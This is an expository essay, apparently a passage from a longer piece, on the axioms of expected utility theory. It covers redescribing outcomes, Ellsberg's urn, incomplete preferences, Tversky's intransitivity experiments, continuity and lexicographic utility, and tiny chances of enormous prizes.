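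The usual fix is to include the toss in the description of the outcomes. Let *S′* be "the son wins the car in a fair toss" and *D′* be "the daughter wins the car in a fair toss". If *S* and *D* have a utility of 0 and *S′* and *D′* have a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and ranks above both *S* and *D*. Preferring the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of *S* and *D*.

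The longer description records a difference that the mother cares about. Suppose the daughter wins the toss, and the son argues that their mother should toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the car. The mother can answer that giving his sister the car after she has won a fair toss is different from simply choosing to give it to her.

### What the repair costs

The theorem requires the parent to rank every lottery over the listed outcomes. Once *S′* is listed, one of these lotteries gives *S′* with probability 1, which means the son is certain to win a fair toss. A toss he is certain to win isn't fair, so the parent has to rank a lottery that cannot happen.

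This affects the utilities too. In any possible lottery, *S′* and *D′* have equal probabilities, because they are the two sides of one fair coin. (If she tosses it only when it rains, a change in the forecast changes both probabilities equally.) Her possible choices among these four outcomes therefore determine only the sum of the two utilities. Values of 5 and −3 give every possible lottery the same expected utility as values of 1 and 1, although they make a win for the son look far better than a win for the daughter. To rule out 5 and −3, someone would have to ask her about impossible lotteries, in which *S′* and *D′* have unequal probabilities.

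The LessWrong post recommends the repair but warns that it undermines the theorem, which assumes that the source of the probabilities does not matter to the person. The post points to a theory by the mathematician Ethan Bolker that needs no such assumption. Bolker built on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a person ranks statements instead of lotteries and so does not have to imagine a fair toss with a certain winner. The value of a statement such as "one of the children wins the car in a fair toss" is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

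Mongin and Baccelli (2020) explain the trade-off in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences no longer determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation, and they may not even determine the probabilities. For example, the same preferences may fit two possibilities with equal probabilities and values of 1 and −1, or with probabilities of ¾ and ¼ and values of ⅔ and −2.

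Another suggestion in the post is to keep the original outcomes and read indifference more loosely, as an unwillingness to give anything up for one option over another. The parent may then like the toss best, as long as fairness only breaks ties. The post tests this with a draw that gives each child a 49% chance of the car and leaves a 2% chance that nobody gets it. If she would rather give the car to her daughter than accept this draw, the original outcomes still describe her well enough. But a parent might well accept a 2% risk for fairness, and then her preferences conflict with independence again.

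### Descriptions that fit anything

If a modeller may add details to the outcomes, it is hard to say how much detail is too much. Transitivity rules out the patient's earlier cycle, in which she prefers drugs to an implant, the implant to exercises, and exercises to drugs. But the modeller can split each treatment by the alternative she turned down, so that "drugs instead of the implant" and "drugs instead of exercises" are different outcomes. There are now six outcomes, and each occurs in only one of her three choices. If the modeller assigns a utility of 1 to the three she takes and 0 to the three she refuses, her preferences no longer form a cycle.

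The same method would have worked if she had made the opposite choice every time, so transitivity no longer rules out anything she could do. It still applies to comparisons such as "drugs instead of the implant" against "exercises instead of drugs", but nobody can offer her that choice. The six outcomes form fifteen pairs, and she can face only three of them as choices. The modeller invents the other twelve comparisons so that they obey the axioms.

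Baccelli and Mongin collect complaints about this from decision theorists of the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on redescription, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". The theory would then fit every choice, so it could neither predict what people will choose nor show that anyone has chosen badly.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, agrees that any behaviour can fit the theory and thinks this is as it should be. However odd the behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and for that person the behaviour is a good way to achieve the goal. He considers the dispute largely verbal, because economists want a utility function over goods that yields laws of demand, whereas philosophers want one that covers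 everything the person ultimately cares about. He adds that nobody has shown why a list of goods should count as the correct description and every other list as a "redescription".

Schwarz is right that money and goods have no special status, and it is a mistake to describe outcomes as sums of money and then call people irrational for caring about something else. But on Schwarz's view, a person's values would satisfy the axioms whatever the person did, so a modeller who takes this view cannot claim to have discovered that they do, or use the axioms to criticise anybody. To do either, the modeller needs a limit on how outcomes can be described that does not depend on the choices being examined.

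### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed such a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A modeller should list two outcomes separately when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and should otherwise treat them as one. Winning a fair toss differs from being a parent's favourite in a way that can justify a preference, so the parent may keep her four outcomes. But "drugs instead of the implant" and "drugs instead of exercises" involve the same tablets with the same effects. Unless the patient can point to another difference that justifies a preference, they are one outcome, and her cyclic preferences violate transitivity after all.

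This gives the axioms some content again, but it comes from a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Two people can accept all four axioms and still disagree about whether the parent violates independence, because one of them sees no value in a fair toss if the same child ends up with the car. The axioms cannot settle that disagreement, so anyone who uses the theorem to call a choice irrational has already decided which differences between outcomes to ignore.

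Baccelli and Mongin find Broome's wording ambiguous, because a preference may be rational in the thin sense that it fits with the person's other preferences, or in the thicker sense that she has good grounds for it. They also repeat an objection from the philosopher James Dreier, that a reason that would justify a choice may not be the person's reason for making it. A parent who cares nothing for fairness might prefer the toss because she has muddled the odds. An observer could justify her preference by adding fairness to the outcomes, but she would still have made a mistake.

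Dreier would instead treat two outcomes as different whenever the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin favor this rule, and would use Broome's only where nobody can find out what the person thinks. Finding out may be difficult, though, because the parent can say that she wanted to be fair without having any opinion on whether "won in a fair toss" belongs on a list of outcomes.

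Schwarz objects that Broome's rule leaves no room for unreasonable desires. Suppose the patient would pay to have her operation on an odd-numbered date, though she knows that the date affects nothing else. Under Broome's rule, odd and even dates give the same outcome and so have the same utility, which means she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz would say that she does exactly what she should given her desire, and that the desire itself deserves criticism. This diagnosis seems clearer for someone who wants to model what she values, but it doesn't answer Tversky.

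Baccelli and Mongin argue that all these rules miss the main problem because they accept or reject a redescription as it stands. Rewriting the parent's outcomes makes her preference consistent with independence but does not explain it. A parent who hated coin tosses would satisfy independence equally well, with *S′* and *D′* given a utility of −1. The rewriting is also incomplete. If a fair toss matters to the first parent, a draw that gives her son a 60% chance presumably has some merit, and one that gives him a 90% chance has less. Each draw therefore needs its own pair of outcomes, and if nothing connects their utilities, she can value the draws in any pattern without violating independence.

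Baccelli and Mongin would therefore accept a redescription only if someone can develop it into a proper theory. In the parent's case, one might suppose that a draw in which the son has a chance *p* is worth 4*p*(1 − *p*). That makes a fair toss worth 1, a 60% draw 0.96, a 90% draw 0.36 and a certain gift 0. Her choices could refute this theory, since it implies that she should give up very little to turn a 60% draw into a fair toss, and a good deal more to improve a 90% draw. But 4*p*(1 − *p*) contains the square of a probability, so it is not an average of utilities assigned to *S* and *D*. Baccelli and Mongin expect this. They tried the method on Sen's cases, where it partly worked, and on the Allais choices between gambles for money, where it failed, and they conclude that a well-developed redescription almost always borrows from a rival to expected utility theory.

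### When nobody knows the odds

An outcome can also contain uncertainty of its own. A patient facing "chronic pain for the rest of her life" may find relief if somebody invents a better drug next year, and no hospital has records from which to work out the chance of that. The theorem requires known probabilities, and it requires the patient not to care where they come from. It treats a 0.1 probability of death the same whether the cause is a surgeon's mistake or a reaction to the anaesthetic, though she might accept one risk and resent the other.

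In Savage's 1954 theory, a person ranks acts instead of lotteries, and the probabilities are not known in advance. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, which is one way the uncertain facts may turn out. From seven postulates about the person's ranking, Savage derived a utility function and a single set of probabilities such that she prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probabilities represent her own beliefs, which her bets reveal. If she would rather bet on one event than on another for the same prize, she considers the first event more likely.

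Suppose a surgeon has just developed a new procedure. We ask a patient whether she would rather win $100 if somebody else survives it, or if she draws a white ball from an urn of 100 balls, 80 of them white. We then change the number of white balls until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 87, she assigns a probability of 0.87 to the other person surviving. The bet has to be about somebody else because Savage's theory requires a prize to be worth the same in every state, and $100 would be worth little to her if she died.

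The theory also has demanding requirements. An act can assign any outcome to any state, so the patient has to rank an act that gives her full health in the state where the operation kills her. Mongin and Baccelli add that one of the postulates requires infinitely many states, although Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann avoided this in a 1963 version.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing that shared outcome with another in both acts should not change their ranking. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this principle in 1961 with an example about drawing a ball from an urn. In the small version that Baccelli and Mongin use, the urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Someone draws one ball, and each bet on its color pays $100 or nothing.

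| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with the known chance. If such a person gives the three colours probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, the first preference requires *r* > *b*, and the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both, however much she values money. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle because, as the table shows, the second pair of bets differs from the first only in paying $100 on yellow instead of nothing. Savage himself chose this way when Ellsberg put the problem to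 him. A few people preferred the unknown chance both times, which also violates the principle, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable than the majority.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not apply to a bet on black because nobody knows its probability, so the urn is not a counterexample. A modeller would be mistaken to substitute a best guess and apply the theorem anyway. Suppose the patient is indifferent between living with her pain and having an established operation with an 85% survival rate. The surgeon can only estimate the survival rate of the new procedure, and the patient requires an estimate of 95% before she considers it as good as living with her pain. If the modeller treats the estimate as a known probability, the utility of living with her pain rises from 0.85 to 0.95, though the pain has not changed.

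Baccelli and Mongin judge that redescription comes closest to success with this urn, where it keeps the outcomes the same and describes the uncertainty more fully. If the red ball is numbered 1 and the others 2 and 3, there are four possible urns, since balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow. If a person considers the four urns equally likely, and each ball within an urn equally likely to be drawn, the middle column of chances counts twice, because two of the four urns contain one black ball and one yellow.

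| Bet | Chance if both are black | Chance if one is black, one yellow | Chance if both are yellow | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

Averaging the chances makes red and black equally good. If she takes the square root of each chance before averaging, the urns that give her a poor chance count for more, and she makes the choices that Ellsberg observed. Economists have developed several theories of this kind, called second-order expected utility. These theories calculate the expected utility of the draw from each possible urn, apply a curved function such as the square root to each result, and then average over the urns, much as Bernoulli applied a curved function to amounts of money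 to get their value.

### What reduction leaves out

The curve implies that an uncertain urn followed by a draw is worse than a single draw with the same overall chance. If someone chose the urn by a lottery with known odds, a person who still preferred red would violate reduction of compound lotteries. Mongin and Baccelli point out that this assumption, which is not one of the usual four axioms, enters with the definition of a lottery. Once a modeller writes lotteries as lists of outcomes and probabilities, a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent are the same list, so the modeller cannot represent a preference between them.

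Chen and Schonger, in *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion*, tested something close to it. They found the sure sum that each subject considered as good as a given lottery, then used that sum as one of three prizes in a choice between bets with unknown odds. Independence implies indifference between the bets, and so do four well-known theories of how people deal with unknown odds. The results of three experiments went against indifference. *Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* raises the question of whether such a result counts against the four theories or against "reduction", the assumption that one may swap a sure sum for the lottery it matches. The proof of the theorem makes the same swap when it replaces each outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. But swapping a prize is not the same as multiplying out the stages of a lottery, and the bets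 had unknown odds, so the experiments give reason to doubt the replacement step without showing how people treat a two-stage lottery whose odds they know.

Someone might care about the stages of a lottery because of what it is like to wait between them. Suppose the surgeon can replace the patient's operation with two smaller ones, six months apart. Nineteen patients in twenty survive the first, and eighteen in nineteen of those survive the second, so eighteen in twenty survive both. As a lottery, this is identical to the original operation, but it may be much worse for the patient because she would spend six months dreading the second operation. The modeller can change the outcome to "full health after six months of dread", but this raises the same problem as in the parent's case. The patient has to rank that outcome as a certainty, and if she were certain of full health, she would have nothing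 to dread.

Other people enjoy the suspense. Someone who bets a little on a horse race may be paying for two exciting minutes, and a list of prizes and probabilities leaves out that excitement. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and wrote that the concept of a "specific utility of gambling" "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level". Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, complains that readers have often misinterpreted von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility functions by paying too little attention to this exclusion.

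Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, suggest what the contradiction may have been. In their model, a person ranks gambles by expected utility but values sure outcomes on a separate scale, which can include a bonus for not having to gamble. Suppose the patient gives full health a utility of 1, a faint ache 0.99 and a slightly stronger ache 0.98, and that certainty adds 0.05. The stronger ache is then worth 1.03 if it is certain, while an even chance of full health or the faint ache is worth 0.995. She chooses the stronger ache, although both possible results of the gamble are better. Economists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and few would defend it. Diecidue and colleagues show that a utility of gambling almost unavoidably leads either to such choices or to a violation of transitivity, which may explain why so few theorists have tried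 to model it.

Whether the patient is being foolish again depends on how the outcomes are described. If the gamble also means waiting a month for the result, her choice may make sense, and "full health" was an incomplete description of one of its outcomes. Diecidue and colleagues likewise say that the bonus can be reasonable if it represents a real drawback of taking risks, such as the trouble of drawing up a contract or having to wait for a prize.

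People's preference between two outcomes can reverse when the outcomes are part of a gamble. Diecidue and colleagues describe a study by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in which participants preferred death to severe impairment after a stroke when either was certain. When they chose between a 25% chance of death and a 25% chance of impairment, with full recovery otherwise, they preferred to risk the impairment. A modeller who had asked only about certain outcomes would have ranked the two wrongly for patients facing that gamble.

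## Checking whether a person ranks everything and accepts every trade-off

A modeller who has settled on the outcomes and probabilities can start checking whether the person's preferences satisfy the axioms. Completeness is a good one to check first, because the other axioms are about rankings that the person may not have.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated completeness as an idealisation of how people really are, so whether it holds is a question of fact. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate or even convenient. The mathematician Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of people, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as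 a standard of rationality. For example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the gamble if the odds are reversed. She may decline to say at exactly what odds her preference switches, and Aumann doubted that rationality required her to say.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose a graduate shrugs when someone asks her to choose between a career in law and one in philosophy. She may be indifferent, or she may have no ranking at all. Philosophers separate the two by improving one of the options slightly. In a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang, which Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, examines step by step, the improvement is an extra $1,000 of salary for the lawyer. If the law job pays $90,000, the graduate's preferences might be these:

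- She prefers neither the law job nor philosophy to the other.
- She prefers the law job at $91,000 to the law job at $90,000.
- She does not prefer the law job at $91,000 to philosophy.

If she were indifferent between philosophy and the law job at $90,000, transitivity would require her to prefer the law job at $91,000 to philosophy. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

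The test also shows the range of salaries over which she prefers neither option. She might prefer law only if it pays at least $130,000, and philosophy only if the law salary drops to $70,000. If she were indifferent, one extra dollar would be enough to make her prefer law. The test predates the debate about careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Savage's 1954 book and a full version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa.

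Some philosophers deny that such cases show a real gap. The graduate may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet, and a year in a law office might reveal it. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. Chang thinks the two careers are comparable, but in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". More interviews could produce a ranking if the graduate merely lacks information, but not if "better" is vague or the careers are on a par. In those cases, the modeller would have to invent a single utility for philosophy.

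Raleigh objects instead that the argument assumes transitivity. Someone equally sure of completeness can use the same three preferences to argue against transitivity. The graduate prefers neither career, so by completeness she is indifferent. The raise makes the law job better without making it better than philosophy, so transitivity fails. Raleigh concludes that we cannot tell from the example alone which axiom to drop, and mentions a survey by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people faced with such cases would violate transitivity. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs both axioms, so the graduate has no VNM utility function whichever one fails, but which one fails affects what to use instead.

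### Several utility functions at once

Aumann showed that much of the theory survives without completeness. In his version a person still has a utility function, and whenever she prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. Take the patient who was torn between two views of her pain, one giving it a utility of 0.85 and the other 0.95. A function that sets the pain at 0.9 never contradicts a preference she has. It also puts the pain above an operation with an 89% survival rate, though, and she has no ranking of those two. Anyone who reads this function as an ordinary VNM utility will credit her with preferences she lacks. (The mathematics was delicate too. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear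 functions defines the preferences, or if one assumes a stronger form of continuity.)

It is more informative to keep both of her views. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had imagined something like this without developing it, and in 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the theorem that people now use. As Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states it, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

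*L* ≽ *M* exactly when EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*) for every *u* in *U*.

With finitely many outcomes, such a set exists if and only if the person finds every lottery as good as itself and her preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. The original theorem is the special case where the set contains only one function.

The patient's set contains two utility functions. The table shows her expected utilities for three versions of the operation, for living with the pain, and for the experimental drug, which cures half of patients, leaves 45% in pain and kills 5%.

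| Option | If pain is 0.85 | If pain is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, 97% survive | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Operation, 90% survive | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Experimental drug | 0.8825 | 0.9275 |
| Living with the pain | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Operation, 80% survive | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The 97% operation is the best of the five on both views, and the 80% operation is the worst. She doesn't rank the other three against each other, because the two views put them in opposite orders. So she ranks seven of the ten pairs, and a doctor could use those seven to rule out the 80% operation without settling how bad her pain is.

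The set is not quite unique. Adding a third view on which the pain has a utility of 0.9 would change nothing, because its expected utilities are the averages of those on the other two views, so any option that is at least as good on both is also at least as good on the third. Adding a view on which the pain has a utility of 0.97 would remove some of her preferences, such as the one for a 96% operation over the pain. Her preferences therefore determine a range from 0.85 to 0.95 rather than a single number, and Leonetti proves a general version of this result. If there are too many outcomes to put in a list, as there are with all possible lengths of life, some preferences satisfy the same kind of axioms but have no such set, unless one strengthens the continuity axiom.

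The functions can stand for different things, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Leonetti mentions a person who is unsure of her future tastes or attitude to risk, a car buyer who weighs price against safety and style, and a group that prefers one policy to another only if every member does. The theorem also doesn't predict what the patient will do if a doctor asks her to choose between the pain and the 90% operation this afternoon.

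### Forced answers

A patient who is torn between two options will still have to do something, and a survey will record it as a preference. The paper *CurmElo* describes a survey method that builds rankings from forced choices. It draws on a definition by the economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak, under which a person finds *a* at least as good as *b* if she chooses *a* at least half the time. Completeness cannot fail under this definition, because someone who has to pick one of two options will pick at least one of them half the time or more. If the torn patient answers at random, the survey will record a tie.

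A standard gamble also requires a single survival rate. A respondent who can't narrow hers further than 85% to 95% may say 90% to get to the next question.

Or she may keep what she has. Leonetti notes that researchers have linked incomplete preferences to status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current arrangement. Two patients might have the same two views of the pain. The first has made no plans, and when the surgeon offers the 90% operation, she keeps living with the pain. The second already has a date for the operation and goes through with it. Their choices suggest that the pain has a utility of at least 0.9 for the first patient and at most 0.9 for the second, although they have the same preferences.

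Forced answers can also distort checks of the other axioms. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2013) describes a person who is unsure how averse to risk she should be and has several utility functions for money. For each function, she works out the sure sum that is as good as a given gamble, and she values the gamble at the lowest of these sums. A sure $100 is worth $100 under every function, so her caution lowers the value she gives to gambles but not to sure sums. She ranks every pair of gambles, but her ranking can violate independence, even though ranking by any one of her functions would satisfy it.

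A survey can at least look for gaps by allowing "I can't say" as an answer and by repeating the question with one option slightly improved, as in the career example.

### Tversky's gambles

Transitivity is easiest to violate when the differences are tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone with an implanted medical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for turning it up by one setting, which adds a barely noticeable amount of pain. He can never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, yet he may end up in such pain that he would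 give back his whole fortune to return to 0. In both cases, a modeller who asked only about neighbouring options would rank the two ends wrongly.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used small differences between gambles to produce violations of transitivity in the laboratory. He offered students pairs of the following gambles, each of which paid either its prize or nothing.

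| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in black between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. The difference between *a* and *e* is easy to see, so he expected the same students to take the better chance there. Anyone who chooses in both ways must violate transitivity somewhere between *a* and *e*.

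Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who chose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also chose *e* over *a*. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles twenty times, without the option of saying they were indifferent. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

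People who face the same choice twenty times do not always choose the same way, so Tversky tested a version of the axiom called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if someone chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, she also chooses *x* over *z* at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, always in the direction he had predicted, and five of the violations were statistically significant at the 5% level. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

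Another student said he chose the larger payoff when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive. "I do not think so, but I am not sure," he replied. When Tversky explained the transitivity axiom to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

Choosing the eight students in advance was fair, because Tversky was asking whether he could produce reliable violations and said explicitly that he was not asking whether people are transitive in general. A single session he ran with 36 other students is a better guide to the general question. Even though the same gambles were designed to produce the predicted pattern, only 13 of the 36 showed it. The number fell to six when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and to eight when he reduced the gaps between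 the prizes.

### Changing your mind

The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and several co-authors dispute that most such data show intransitive preferences. A person may have a transitive ranking every time she chooses, but not always the same one. Suppose she ranks three gambles, from best to worst, *a*, *b*, *c* on a third of occasions, *b*, *c*, *a* on another third, and *c*, *a*, *b* on the rest. She then chooses *a* over *b* two-thirds of the time, and does the same for *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. This pattern violates weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are never cyclic on any one occasion.

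The idea can still fail a test. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which defines the model for people, animals and language models alike, gives the condition that matters here. If P(*xy*) is the probability that someone chooses *x* over *y*, then

P(*xy*) + P(*yz*) − P(*xz*) ≤ 1

for any three options. To see why, suppose she ranks *x* above *y* on 80% of occasions and *y* above *z* on 70%. The two must coincide on at least 50% of occasions, and whenever they do, her ranking also has *x* above *z*. So she has to choose *x* over *z* at least half the time. The person with three rotating rankings just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone can also fail this test while satisfying weak stochastic transitivity, for instance by choosing *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 90% of the time, but *x* over *z* only 60%.

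We can apply this test to Tversky's students using his published percentages. For the student with the clear cycle, the sum for gambles *a*, *d* and *e* is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. That is over the limit, but with only twenty choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. Another student chose *a* over *b* every time, *b* over *e* 55% of the time and *a* over *e* only 20% of the time, which gives 1.35. Chance is a less plausible explanation there, although picking the student with the largest excess out of eight exaggerates the evidence. Changing rankings seem able to explain much of what Tversky saw, but perhaps not all of it.

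The same dispute continues in brain research. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues used a numerical index to identify people with intransitive preferences and looked for signs of intransitivity in their brains. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected in a commentary that the index was not based on any model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants using both weak stochastic transitivity and the model of changing rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) tested people with and without damage to a region at the front of the brain. Participants chose between pairs of artworks, brands and gambles, with five of each, and saw every pair fifteen times. A probabilistic model of transitivity fitted most participants, including everyone with the damage. The choices of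 people with the damage had looked like good candidates for real intransitivity because they varied so much.

If Regenwetter is right, people violate transitivity less often than Tversky's results suggest, but this does little to help someone who wants a single utility function for the patient. A changeable patient has one ranking on Monday and another on Thursday, and each might satisfy all four axioms. An average of her answers over the week may match neither ranking. She is also hard to distinguish from the torn patient, who holds two views at the same time and picks one when she has to answer.

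### A dollar, a cent and death

Continuity requires a person to accept trade-offs that sound absurd. Almost everybody prefers a dollar to a cent and a cent to death. For anyone with these preferences, the axiom implies that some gamble between a dollar and death is exactly as good as a cent for certain, so they must be willing to accept some risk of death to gain an extra 99 cents.

Risking death to get a dollar instead of a cent sounds less absurd once we work out how small the risk can be, and people do cross busy roads to save a dollar. Suppose someone would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and that smaller sums and smaller risks are worth proportionally less to her. Then the extra 99 cents makes up for a risk of about one in ten million. If a dollar has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the cent has a utility of about 0.9999999.

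No refusal can show that she violates the axiom. If she turns down the gamble at a risk of one in a million, she might still accept it at one in a billion, and an interviewer can't test every smaller risk. Evidence that she satisfies the axiom is easier to get, because one gamble that she prefers to the cent and one that she likes less than the cent are enough to satisfy the two-probability version of continuity for these three outcomes. If she refuses every gamble she is offered, the modeller can conclude that she violates the axiom only by taking her word that no risk is small enough.

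In *VNM expected utility theory*, the mathematician Andrew Critch gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red ones. If immortality is also a possible outcome, continuity requires her to give up some small chance of it to get the green socks. Critch doesn't think she must do this to be rational, and he regards continuity as the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard of rationality.

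### Utilities in order of importance

Dropping continuity is fairly harmless. Melvin Hausner worked out the resulting theory for the RAND Corporation in 1952. Each outcome gets an ordered list of utilities instead of a single one. A person comparing two lotteries chooses the one with the higher expected value of the first utility. If those values are equal, she compares the expected values of the second utility, and so on. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

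The patient who puts survival before everything else has preferences of this kind. Her first utility is 1 for any outcome in which she lives and 0 for death. Her second is 1 for full health and 0 for both pain and death. Living with the pain scores (1, 0) and the surgeon's operation scores (0.9, 0.9), so she declines the operation. Another operation that also kills one patient in ten but cures only half of the survivors scores (0.9, 0.45). The two operations tie on the first utility, so she uses the second and prefers the surgeon's. The torn patient also has two utility functions, but she has no ranking when they rank two options differently, whereas this patient follows her first utility.

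McCarthy and colleagues define exactly what it means for one difference to be infinitely more important than another. Suppose a person is offered a gamble with a small chance of a big loss and otherwise a small gain. If she would accept it at some chance of loss above zero, the loss is at most finitely many times as important to her as the gain. Continuity is the assumption that this is true of every gain and every loss. In the example of the dollar, the cent and death, the gain is 99 cents and the loss is her life. In Hausner's theory, outcomes can belong to different levels, and no gain at a lower level makes up for any risk at a higher one.

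Critch points out that the lower levels hardly ever affect a decision, because they matter only if two options are exactly equal at the top. Walking to a shop for green socks, for example, changes the chance of being hit by a car. A person with Hausner's preferences who puts survival first should therefore keep thinking about the car for as long as she can, and consider the socks only if time runs out before she finds any difference in risk. Critch's example of time running out is someone bidding in one of two online auctions that are about to close. Critch concludes that Hausner's theory and the original one nearly always give the same answer. People do go out and buy socks, which suggests that very few of them have such preferences about ordinary risks.

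### Preferences that matter in context

Critch himself proposes to keep continuity and change what the theorem is about. On his reading, VNM utility applies only within a context, a particular range of possible outcomes, and represents only preferences strong enough to matter there. A preference is strong enough if the person would give up some probability of the most important outcomes in the context to satisfy it. If the context contains only socks and ice cream, green socks can have a higher utility than red ones. In a context that includes immortality and human extinction, they have the same utility, because the person still likes the green ones better but won't risk anything important for them.

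This changes the meaning of indifference, as in Critch's discussion of the parent with one car and two children. Two outcomes with equal utilities may still differ in ways that she cares about, so a modeller who works in the large context cannot conclude that the colour of her socks doesn't matter to her. The modeller also cannot combine the two scales. If one survey finds that green socks are halfway between red socks and ice cream, and another finds that paralysis is halfway between death and full health, the two midpoints cannot be compared.

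Under this proposal, the person's choices can never show that she violates continuity. Whenever she refuses every gamble between two levels, the modeller can say that the lower preference was not strong in that context. This is a convenient and probably sensible way to build a model, since a study of everyday purchases doesn't need to include immortality. But her choices then can't count as evidence that she accepts trade-offs between her life and small comforts, because the modeller has left those trade-offs out.

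### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

A person who accepts every trade-off can have the opposite problem. Suppose her utilities have no upper limit, and let a sure thing have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. Then for any probability *p*, however small, there is a prize such that she prefers a chance *p* of winning it, and otherwise nothing, to the sure thing. The prize only needs a utility above 1/*p*. If her utility is proportional to years of healthy life, she will give up a guaranteed ten years for a one-in-a-million chance of eleven million years, with immediate death otherwise.

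The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid this. If the patient is certain of ten healthy years, someone could offer to multiply them by ten in exchange for a 1% cut in her chance of getting them. A 99% chance of a hundred years sounds much better than a certain ten. The next trade offers a thousand years with a chance of about 98% (0.99 × 0.99), and it sounds just as good. After a thousand trades the prize is 10¹⁰⁰¹ years, and her chance of getting any of them is about one in 23,000. If each trade was an improvement, transitivity implies that this final gamble is better than the certain ten years.

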